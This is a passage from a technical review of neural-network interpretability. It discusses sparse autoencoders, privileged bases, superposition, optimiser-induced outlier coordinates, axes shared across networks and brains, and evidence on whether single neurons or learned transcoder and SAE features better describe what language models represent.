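Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more pessimistic about SAEs. They trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three image datasets. To score a feature, they used one AI model to caption each patch of an image and a language model to generate a possible description of what the feature responds to from those captions. The language model then used this description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

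These scores may be low partly because captions omit visual detail. In a survey about two features, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human participants' scores, but the survey used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.13 to 0.87).

The measures of interpretability also disagreed. One type of SAE, based on an algorithm called matching pursuit, had the best prediction score in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but in all nine it had the worst score for how similar a feature's images are. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single automatic measure can establish that people will understand SAE features.

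Differences between the SAEs may explain why the two 2026 studies give such different impressions. In the study of human participants, an SAE used 38 features at a time, or about 0.5% of the 7,680 available in most of the models. Two of the three types that Chiaburu and colleagues trained used about 20% and 50% of their features at once, which is barely sparse. The third type, matching pursuit, used 0.8% and had much higher prediction scores than the type that used 20%. The human study also selected features that were important to the model's predictions and excluded those active on more than 10% of patches.

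Neither study scored the transformers' neurons, so neither can show whether SAE features are easier to understand than neurons in these models. The clicking task would work for neurons too, since it needs only images and a map of where each direction is active.

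## Why would features line up with individual neurons at all?

The rotation test on AlexNet showed that units can be easier to interpret than random directions, but it did not show why. Training optimizes only a network's outputs, which the network could often produce equally well with its features along different axes. Whether the axes matter depends mainly on what the network does to a layer's activations next.

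### Rotation before a ReLU

If the next step only multiplies the activations h by weights V, changing V can undo any rotation of h, just as it could undo the mixing of the cat and dog detectors. A rotation may therefore spread a feature from unit 7 alone to every unit, and the network will still compute the same thing if V is changed to match.

This no longer works if the network applies a ReLU to each unit before the next weights. In a layer with two units, for example, rotating the values by about 53 degrees turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

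| Values before ReLU | ReLU without rotation | Rotation, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (2.8, 0.4) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |

No choice of later weights can undo this rotation. Without the rotation, ReLU gives the same output for the first two rows and a different one for the third. After the rotation, all three points have only positive coordinates, so ReLU doesn't change them and the next weights compute a linear function of the original values. The three original points lie on a line, and a linear function that has the same value at two points on a line has that value everywhere on the line. So if the next weights give the first two rows the same output, they must give the third row that output too.

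The only reversible linear transformations that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the units, multiply each unit by a positive number, or do both. If a feature has its own unit, these transformations keep it on a single unit.

### Privileged bases

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged if the architecture makes its directions special in a way that may encourage features to align with them. The units of a convolutional network and those inside a transformer's MLP layers (which process each word or image patch separately and apply an elementwise nonlinearity) have a privileged basis by this definition. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, do not have one.

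One reason a feature might align with a single unit is that ReLU acts as a threshold. With a negative bias, a unit that responds only to fur can filter out weak signs of fur and still respond to strong ones. If the unit also responds to wheels, the threshold applies to the combined input, so weak signs of fur and wheels together can activate it.

But a privileged basis only makes alignment possible, and Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't align even when there is one. They also define a middle case, partial alignment, in which each feature direction has non-zero weights on only a few units. The concepts in AlexNet's conv5 roughly fit this case, since most of them needed far fewer than all 256 filters.

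The most direct evidence that activation functions cause alignment comes from experiments that change the function and keep everything else the same. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares two versions of tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The usual version squashes each unit separately. The other squashes only the length of the activation vector:

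f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖

This second function never changes the direction of x, so rotating x before applying it has the same effect as rotating the output, and no basis is privileged. The two functions are equal along the unit axes but differ elsewhere. For example, the usual version turns the vector (2, 1) by about 12 degrees.

Bird used each function in autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. With the usual tanh, the activations tended to collapse into separate clusters arranged around the axes. With the other version, they stayed spread out. A second family of functions, based on leaky ReLU, gave the same pattern. In preliminary results, the clustering came with a higher reconstruction error, so a privileged basis may make the network less accurate.

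In an earlier experiment, Bird (2025, *The Spotlight Resonance Method*) moved the privileged directions away from the units. One autoencoder had 24 units in the layer under study and an activation function that privileged 48 other directions. After training, the activations clustered around some of those directions and not around the units. This is good evidence that the activation function gives units their special status, at least in these networks. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and treats individual neurons as an artefact of the activation functions that designers choose.

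However, Bird's autoencoders are small, and activations that cluster around an axis don't necessarily share a meaning that people can recognise. Bird reports some units that matched human categories, but notes that clustering across a whole dataset only suggests that such units exist.

### More features than units

Superposition is the main explanation for why so many units are polysemantic, even if a privileged basis encourages alignment. A layer with more features than units can't give each feature its own unit.

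Elhage and colleagues studied when this happens in a model small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list x into a vector h with only m dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over features and inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i. In a real network, an important feature would be one that helps a lot with the task, such as a floppy-ear detector in a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds.

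In one experiment, the model had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the model gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As features became sparser, the ReLU model represented more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, often in pairs with opposite directions, and at high sparsity every feature shared dimensions with others.

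The loss when only one feature is active, with a value of 1, shows why. Summing over which feature that is gives

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to restore the active feature. The second is the loss from interference, the false activity that feature i causes in the others. If two directions point away from each other, W_j·W_i is negative, and the ReLU sets the interference to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Without the ReLU, negative interference adds as much to the loss as positive interference, and representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

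The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The model can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly, because h is positive for the first feature and negative for the second. Errors occur only when both are active, because their values partly cancel. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the model returns (0.3, 0).

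Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features have an importance of 1. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives a mean loss of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives p²/3.

| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

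Sharing the dimension is better whenever each feature is active less than 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only below 16%, because losing the second feature then matters little, while sharing still damages the first. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is again 16%, but above it the model gives the dimension to the second feature and drops the first.

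Elhage and colleagues trained models across a range of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes for the second feature: the model did not represent it, stored it in superposition, or represented it in its own dimension. The transitions between these outcomes were sharp.

A feature with its own dimension doesn't necessarily have its own unit, however. This model applies no ReLU to h, so its hidden layer has no privileged basis. Replacing W with QW, for any rotation Q, leaves the model's output unchanged, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. The experiments described here therefore explain why features share dimensions, but not why features that don't share them would align with units. That alignment has to come from something else, such as an activation function on the hidden layer.

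### Why a better basis isn't enough

Rotating the axes can't undo superposition, because a layer never has more perpendicular axes than units. When Elhage and colleagues trained their model to represent five features in two dimensions at 90% sparsity, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. No two of these directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can align at most one axis with a feature.

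Far more features fit if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The number of directions that can all be within a fixed small margin of 90 degrees from each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each active feature then adds a little false activity to many others, but this does limited harm if few features are active at once.

Superposition also limits what a weighted sum can recover. In the example with two features and one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂, each feature contributes half of the variance in h, so the best linear readout of x₁ can explain only half of the variance in x₁. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, contrasts this with a readout that includes a ReLU, which recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer. Measuring the best projection avoids the bias towards individual neurons,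 but it can still understate what a layer encodes if the features overlap.

Polysemantic units don't prove that a layer has superposition, though. As Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation alone can produce them, just as it can produce low alignment scores. If a layer's two features lie along x + y and x − y, both units respond to both features, but a 45-degree rotation separates the features completely.

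The number of features in a real layer also depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, but then a mixture such as "cat plus car" would count. Defining them as properties that people understand would exclude any that people don't understand yet. They tentatively prefer to call something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, and acknowledge that this is slightly circular. This definition also assumes that features align with neurons, so it would be a poor starting point for testing whether they do. They say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

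### The residual stream and Adam

Transformers provide a test of whether units can be special without an activation function. A transformer passes information between its layers through the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Each layer applies a linear transformation when it reads from the stream and another when it writes to it. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust these transformations to match, much as with h and V above. The stream's coordinates should therefore be no more meaningful than any other directions. (The units inside an MLP layer are different, because a nonlinearity acts on each of them.)

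In practice, Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found similar outliers in a language model with 200 million parameters. Its stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. If features pointed in random directions, each would contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to any one coordinate.

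Kurtosis measures the effect without requiring a threshold. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, computed here over the coordinates of one activation vector. If each feature has a random direction, the coordinates should look normally distributed, which gives a kurtosis of 3. If all the activity were in one of the 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis would be about 1,280. The real stream had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

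They then tested possible causes:

- **Normalisation.** LayerNorm, which rescales the activations before each layer reads them, depends slightly on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes preferable. But randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its loss.
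- **The basis of the weights.** They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computation. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared.

Both models trained with rotations performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special coordinates in its residual stream. These coordinates seem to be a side effect of training.

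The main remaining possible explanation was the optimiser, Adam. Ordinary gradient descent changes all the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes rotates the step. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so it treats directions along the axes differently from others. If the gradient is steady and points along one axis, Adam's step is roughly (1, 0) times the learning rate. If a gradient of the same size points halfway between two axes, the step is roughly (1, 1) times the learning rate, which is √2 times as long.

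Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus tested whether it was in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024), by training a language model with 12 million parameters on simple stories. The model developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam, but its residual stream had no privileged basis when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't scale each weight's update separately. They concluded that Adam is the cause.

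These experiments show that the optimiser can make some coordinates statistically special, but not that those coordinates represent anything people would recognise. A coordinate can have huge values and still respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

### Do different networks learn the same axes?

If a layer's axes were arbitrary, two networks trained separately on the same task should learn unrelated axes, even if their layers contained the same information. We can therefore test whether the axes are special by comparing them across networks, without interpreting any of them.

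Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that under certain conditions, the neuron axes of two networks must match. Suppose that in each of two consecutive layers, the values of one network's units before the nonlinearity are an affine transformation of the other's, with no information lost. Each ReLU unit creates a kink in the next layer's values, a sudden change of slope at the point where the unit switches on. An affine transformation can stretch or mix the values but can't add or remove a kink. The kinks must therefore occur in the same places in both networks, so the units that create them must match except for scale.

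This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that some inputs switch them on, others switch them off, and the next layer depends on them. If the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d, at least m/d of the layer's units must match. For example, if a task requires 300 units in a layer of 512, at least 300 must match, or about 59% of the layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks create privileged axes. They also derive approximate versions of the result, because real networks never satisfy the assumptions exactly. Matching units need not be interpretable, since two networks could share the same polysemantic units.

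Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report finding consistent axes between people, between convolutional networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have advantages over others, including needing fewer active neurons and less wiring.

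A related experiment tested whether the axes help a network perform its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers with an added reward for either matching or avoiding a reference network's axes in one layer. The networks that matched were more accurate for every layer tested, and the difference grew with depth. The axes may not be the cause, because matching a network that already performs the task provides extra information about how to perform it, and the alignment measure also reflects the layer's activity as a whole. Matching a rotated copy of the reference layer would be a useful control, since the copy contains the same information along different axes.

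Some units recur across networks more consistently than others. According to *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026), units that match well across networks respond most strongly to similar images, while unmatched units show divergent patterns. Networks can also share directions that aren't individual units. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that diverse vision networks share a set of latent dimensions, and that reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changes its similarity to the human brain.

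### Shared axes without an activation function

The proof by Yamins and Nayebi relies on nonlinearities, but specialised units also occur in layers that have none. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used layer outputs from vision transformers and other networks to predict one person's brain scans. They fitted a linear model, kept only the units with the largest weights and fitted it again. They counted a layer as specialised if a few units accounted for most of the prediction accuracy, and they compared each layer with randomly rotated versions of itself.

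Some transformers were highly specialised even though no nonlinearity acts on their layer outputs. With the same architecture, specialisation was greater after self-supervised training or training on images with captions than after ordinary training on labels. The optimiser could explain this difference only if it also differed between the training methods. However, the evidence from a single person's scans is weak.

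de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, provide a larger test on the residual streams of 12 language models. (Three of the models are not transformers but have a comparable stream.) They recorded each model's activations on 627 sentences. For every unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another, and then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes.

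The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The correlation with random axes was almost as high partly because each unit is matched to the best of many candidates. Most of the similarity between these models therefore does not depend on their particular axes.

Comparisons with other targets showed the same pattern. When de Varda and colleagues matched the models to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of scans and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It also reduced the match with linguistic features such as correct grammar, word meaning and emotional tone. However, when they searched for the rotation that gave the best match, it beat the original axes for every model and target, mostly by a wide margin. They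 call the original axes partially canonical.

A single rotation fitted to all 16 of the linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. This is at most weak evidence against superposition, because 16 tasks are few compared with the hundreds of dimensions in these streams. A layer could have perpendicular directions for all 16 and still represent thousands of other features along overlapping directions.

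The advantage of the original axes also grew during training. In pairs of small models that differed only in random seed and the order of training data, it averaged 0.003 before training (not statistically distinguishable from zero) and 0.014 at the end. This is consistent with a cause in the training process, such as the Adam optimizer. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate of the residual stream might also get its selectivity from the few MLP units that contribute most to it, but they haven't tested this.

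### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether single neurons are the right thing to study. Some neurons in the human temporal lobe respond to one particular person or object across different formats. But according to a summary by de Varda and colleagues, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) and Mante and colleagues (2013) found that many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once, and that these responses change with context. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and it resembles polysemanticity in artificial networks.

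A mixed neuron can be useful because it combines signals. In the earlier example, two units with activations x and y were (0, 0) or (1, 1) for cats and (0, 1) or (1, 0) for dogs, and no weighted sum separated the classes. Suppose we add a third unit that is active only when both others are, with activation xy. The sum x + y − 2xy is 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog. The third unit doesn't represent cats or dogs and would look unhelpful on its own, but it lets a linear readout recover the class.

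Mixed selectivity is evidence against the idea that each neuron represents one thing, but the neuron axes can still be special, because a neuron that responds to three aspects of a task can carry more information about them than a random combination of neurons would. How closely features align with neurons may also differ between brain areas. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in sensory areas and vision networks than in language models, and suggest that language requires the same units to serve more purposes.

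The evidence for shared axes in human brains also comes largely from scans, and each point in a scan averages the activity of many neurons. Neighbouring neurons could have different mixed responses while their average favours faces or places in every person scanned. Consistent axes in scans are therefore compatible with the mixed neurons recorded in macaques, and are weak evidence about whether single neurons are selective.

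## In language models, do single neurons miss what learned features find?

The usual answer has been yes. Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a larger test, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in the much older GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

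Several neurons together may still reveal a concept that no single neuron represents. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) tested this with sparse probing, which uses a linear probe on only k neurons. For a concept such as toxic language, one ranks the neurons by how much their mean activation differs between texts with and without it, keeps the top k and trains a classifier on those. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, this research showed that a few neurons are often enough, which encouraged the view that polysemantic neurons are combinations of underlying features. (The ranking considers each neuron separately, so it would discard a neuron that helps only by cancelling another's noise.)

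If neurons are mixtures, the obvious next step is to look for the ingredients. Many researchers have done this with sparse autoencoders.

### How a learned feature differs from a weighted sum

An SAE feature starts out as a weighted sum. For an activation vector x, feature i has the activation

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

where w_i is a vector of learned weights and b_i is a learned constant. The SAE then tries to rebuild x by adding up the active features, each in its own direction d_i:

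x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here c is a constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so training favours solutions in which each input activates only a few features.

Unlike the plain projection w_i·x, a feature has a threshold. Suppose the projection is 1 for text about bridges and ranges from 0 to 0.4 for other text, with a mean of 0.2, which gives an SI of 0.67. With b_i = −0.5, the feature's activation is 0.5 for bridges and 0 for everything else, so its SI is 1. The threshold removes the weak responses to other text, which would add up to a lot of noise if the SAE summed a million such directions. It doesn't make bridges easier to recognise, because a cutoff of 0.5 on the projection would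 already do so perfectly.

An SAE can also have far more features than the layer has dimensions. A rotation only gives as many directions as there are dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. In the earlier example of two features that share one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂, no weighted sum recovers either feature well. But an SAE could use ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second, and both would be exact whenever only one feature is active.

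### The evidence for learned features

Bricken and colleagues (2023) found interpretable SAE features in a one-layer language model. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a full-sized model by training three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and together the active features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

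One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to many kinds of errors in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether SAE features copy neurons in earlier layers, which would make SAEs less useful. They correlated each feature in a random sample from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less.

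Correlation is a weak test here because a feature has a threshold and a neuron's ordinary activation doesn't. Suppose a feature copied one neuron exactly but was active only for the top 2.3% of its activations. If those activations were normally distributed, the correlation between the feature and the neuron would be 0.30. Features in the smallest SAE are active much less often, on fewer than 0.03% of tokens on average, and a perfect copy that rare would have a correlation of about 0.05. The true correlations would probably be higher, since real neurons tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Still, a feature with a correlation below 0.3 could be following the top of one neuron's range.

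Templeton and colleagues also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the two. This is better evidence that the features are new. One might also expect this mismatch in the residual stream, because it adds up the outputs of many layers and a single feature there can combine neurons from all of them.

They then compared how easy features and neurons are to understand. In a comparison of 50 random features with 50 random neurons, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and seemed much less interpretable. Claude 3 Opus also wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for the features. The features also scored higher on specificity, a rating from 0 to 3 of how well a description fits the text that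 activates a feature or neuron.

These results concern how clearly SAE features and single neurons can be described. An SAE gives a clearer list of the things a model recognises than the neurons taken one by one.

### Which numbers are the neurons?

A comparison between features and neurons also depends on which numbers one calls neurons. In most recent open language models, an MLP layer receives a vector x and computes

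h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

where σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, h has 14,336 entries and m has 4,096. A nonlinearity acts on each entry of h separately, so h has a privileged basis and its entries are neurons in the usual sense. The entries of m are only weighted sums of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with learned features treated the entries of m as the neurons. This puts neurons at a large disadvantage, because when a neuron in h is active, W_down adds a multiple of one fixed vector to m, and that vector can be non-zero in nearly every entry. If the vector were (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for example, capturing the effect of a single neuron would take all four entries of m.

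They measured how much this matters by searching for circuits, which are small sets of components that can perform a task without the rest. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" and not "has". Their score s(C) was the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb when only circuit C works normally and every other component stays at its average activation. Two measures compare this with the full model M and with a model in which every component stays at its average, ∅:

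faithfulness = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

completeness = (s(C̄) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

C̄ is everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it performs as well as the full model, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. If the difference between the verbs is normally 4 and drops to 0 when everything is set to its average, a circuit that produces a difference of 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95.

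Circuits of entries in h were about 100 times smaller than circuits of entries in m. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, so Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the entries. They had used integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's effect by averaging gradients at several points (here ten) between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "secretaries" and one with "secretary". They switched to RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constant multipliers for a given sentence, so it needs only one gradient. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap to the SAE features closed.

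So earlier comparisons had overestimated how widely this computation spreads over neurons, because they used a different vector and a noisier way of finding the important entries. The main test used artificial sentence templates and covered one simple kind of grammar. But Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for steps in factual reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state on the way to the state's capital, and they could change the model's answer by changing these neurons' activations.

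A circuit can be small even if its neurons have more than one meaning. A neuron could help with verb agreement in one sentence and with something unrelated in another, and the circuit for the first sentence would be just as small. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that neurons are hard to describe.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Neurons and transcoder features each read from one direction in the layer's input and write to one direction in its output, so one can check directly whether their directions match.

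A neuron in this kind of MLP layer has two reading directions. Its activation is σ(g)u, where g and u are its entries in W_gate x and W_up x. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly gu and has the same sign as u. If g and u are also similar in size, a positive activation depends mostly on the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors, and a negative one on their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones.

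A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely by chance. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the input has 2,560 dimensions and each layer has 20,480 candidates after neurons are split by sign, so the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.08.

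The table shows how common neuron features are in several of the models, measured two thirds of the way through each one. The last column is the share of all feature activations that come from neuron features.

| Model | Share of features that copy a neuron | Share of activations from these features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
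| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

(Where there are two transcoders for a model, the table gives the sparser one for Gemma and the narrower one for Llama 3.1 8B. The features of the Llama 3.2 1B transcoder can also write to later layers.)

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron, which agrees with the middle column. The two columns differ because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features on average. In late layers, they therefore make up about half or more of the activity in most models. Early layers of Gemma 3 4B have almost no neuron features.

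A neuron's activation also predicts when its matching neuron feature is active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the feature was typically active about a third as often as the neuron, so the transcoder seems to copy only part of the neuron's range.

### Are the other features real?

A transcoder feature that matches no neuron might be a combination of neurons that the model uses, or an arbitrary direction that happens to help reconstruction.

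Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with different random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million, only 22,000 recurred, or about 2%, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. The number of recurring features grew much more slowly than the size of the transcoder, and in the larger transcoders it was close to the number of sign-split neurons in the layer.

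They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP layer's, because a transcoder might produce roughly the right output but respond quite differently to small changes in its input. A Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, and all the other features together gave only about 0.05. In late layers, the most active neurons matched the layer's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

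An MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies one neuron will tend to resemble the Jacobian more than a feature that mixes several. That bias doesn't explain the results for the features' sum, because mixed features could still have added up to the right Jacobian.

The evidence from random restarts is harder to interpret. Two transcoders could divide the same information among different features, much as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. So a feature that doesn't recur may still describe something in the layer, though it wouldn't be the only correct way to describe it.

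Training choices also affect how many neuron features a transcoder has. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for the restart test, neuron features produced 13% to 25% of activations, compared with 64% in the published transcoder for the same layer, though the restart test's stricter threshold may explain part of the difference. When they started training from the neurons' directions instead of random ones, features with at least a rough match to a neuron accounted for 95% of the activity, up from 65%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Different sets of features can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show which set the model uses.

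### Strong activations and weak ones

Neurons look much better when you consider only their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with a sorting task. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten texts that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, and had to decide which neuron one more text belonged to. They ran the same task with pairs of transcoder features.

The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the examples came from the top of each neuron's range, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole range. AlexNet's supposed butterfly detector showed the same pattern. Its top images were nearly all of monarchs, but the images from the rest of its range were not.

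The difference matters for the comparison with SAEs because a feature's threshold already removes its weakest activations. The comparison is fairer if neurons get a threshold too, for example by keeping only the 64 most active neurons in a layer and setting the others to zero. Whether to do this depends on whether the model uses the weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they studied only strong activations, and suspect that weak ones may be at least as interpretable.

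They also describe a case in which combining neurons helps even at high activations. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the important neurons in one layer are three polysemantic ones, none of them specific to red. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. When such a feature is active, the neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. So the neuron responds to red among other things, and the transcoder feature uses other neurons to distinguish red from the rest.

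Some mixed responses may have a different explanation. Cammarata (2026), cited by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, proposes that much apparent polysemanticity arises when neurons generalise across related patterns. A neuron could then seem to respond to several unrelated things only because the observer hasn't noticed what they share.

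### Reading out concepts and word pairs

Neurons get their best results in sparse probing. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied it to 113 tasks, including sentiment, language and factual recall, with nine combinations of model and dictionary (a set of learned features). When the probe used a single unit, neurons had a higher average AUC than features in every combination. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron averaged 0.883 and the best feature 0.843. With 16 units, the averages were 0.925 for neurons and 0.911 for features.

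These scores are somewhat too high for both, because the best layer for each task was chosen by its score on the test data. AUC can also penalise the sparsity that makes features easy to describe. AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept activates the unit more than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. A feature that is active for 70% of the texts with a concept and for none of the others scores only (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. A neuron whose activation rises slightly for nearly all texts with the concept can score higher, even if something else activates it most strongly.

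Features did better mostly on tasks about recognising word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, half of the texts contained the whole pair and the other half contained only one of its words in the relevant position, so a neuron that recognises just one of the words would not be enough to tell the two halves apart.

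In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, while the best transcoder feature averaged 0.96 to 0.99. With eight neurons, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, in line with the overall mean of 0.988 reported for neurons. A readout from the neurons can therefore recognise the pairs almost perfectly.

They then took the best unit for each pair and checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated that unit most strongly. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features, but almost never for neurons.

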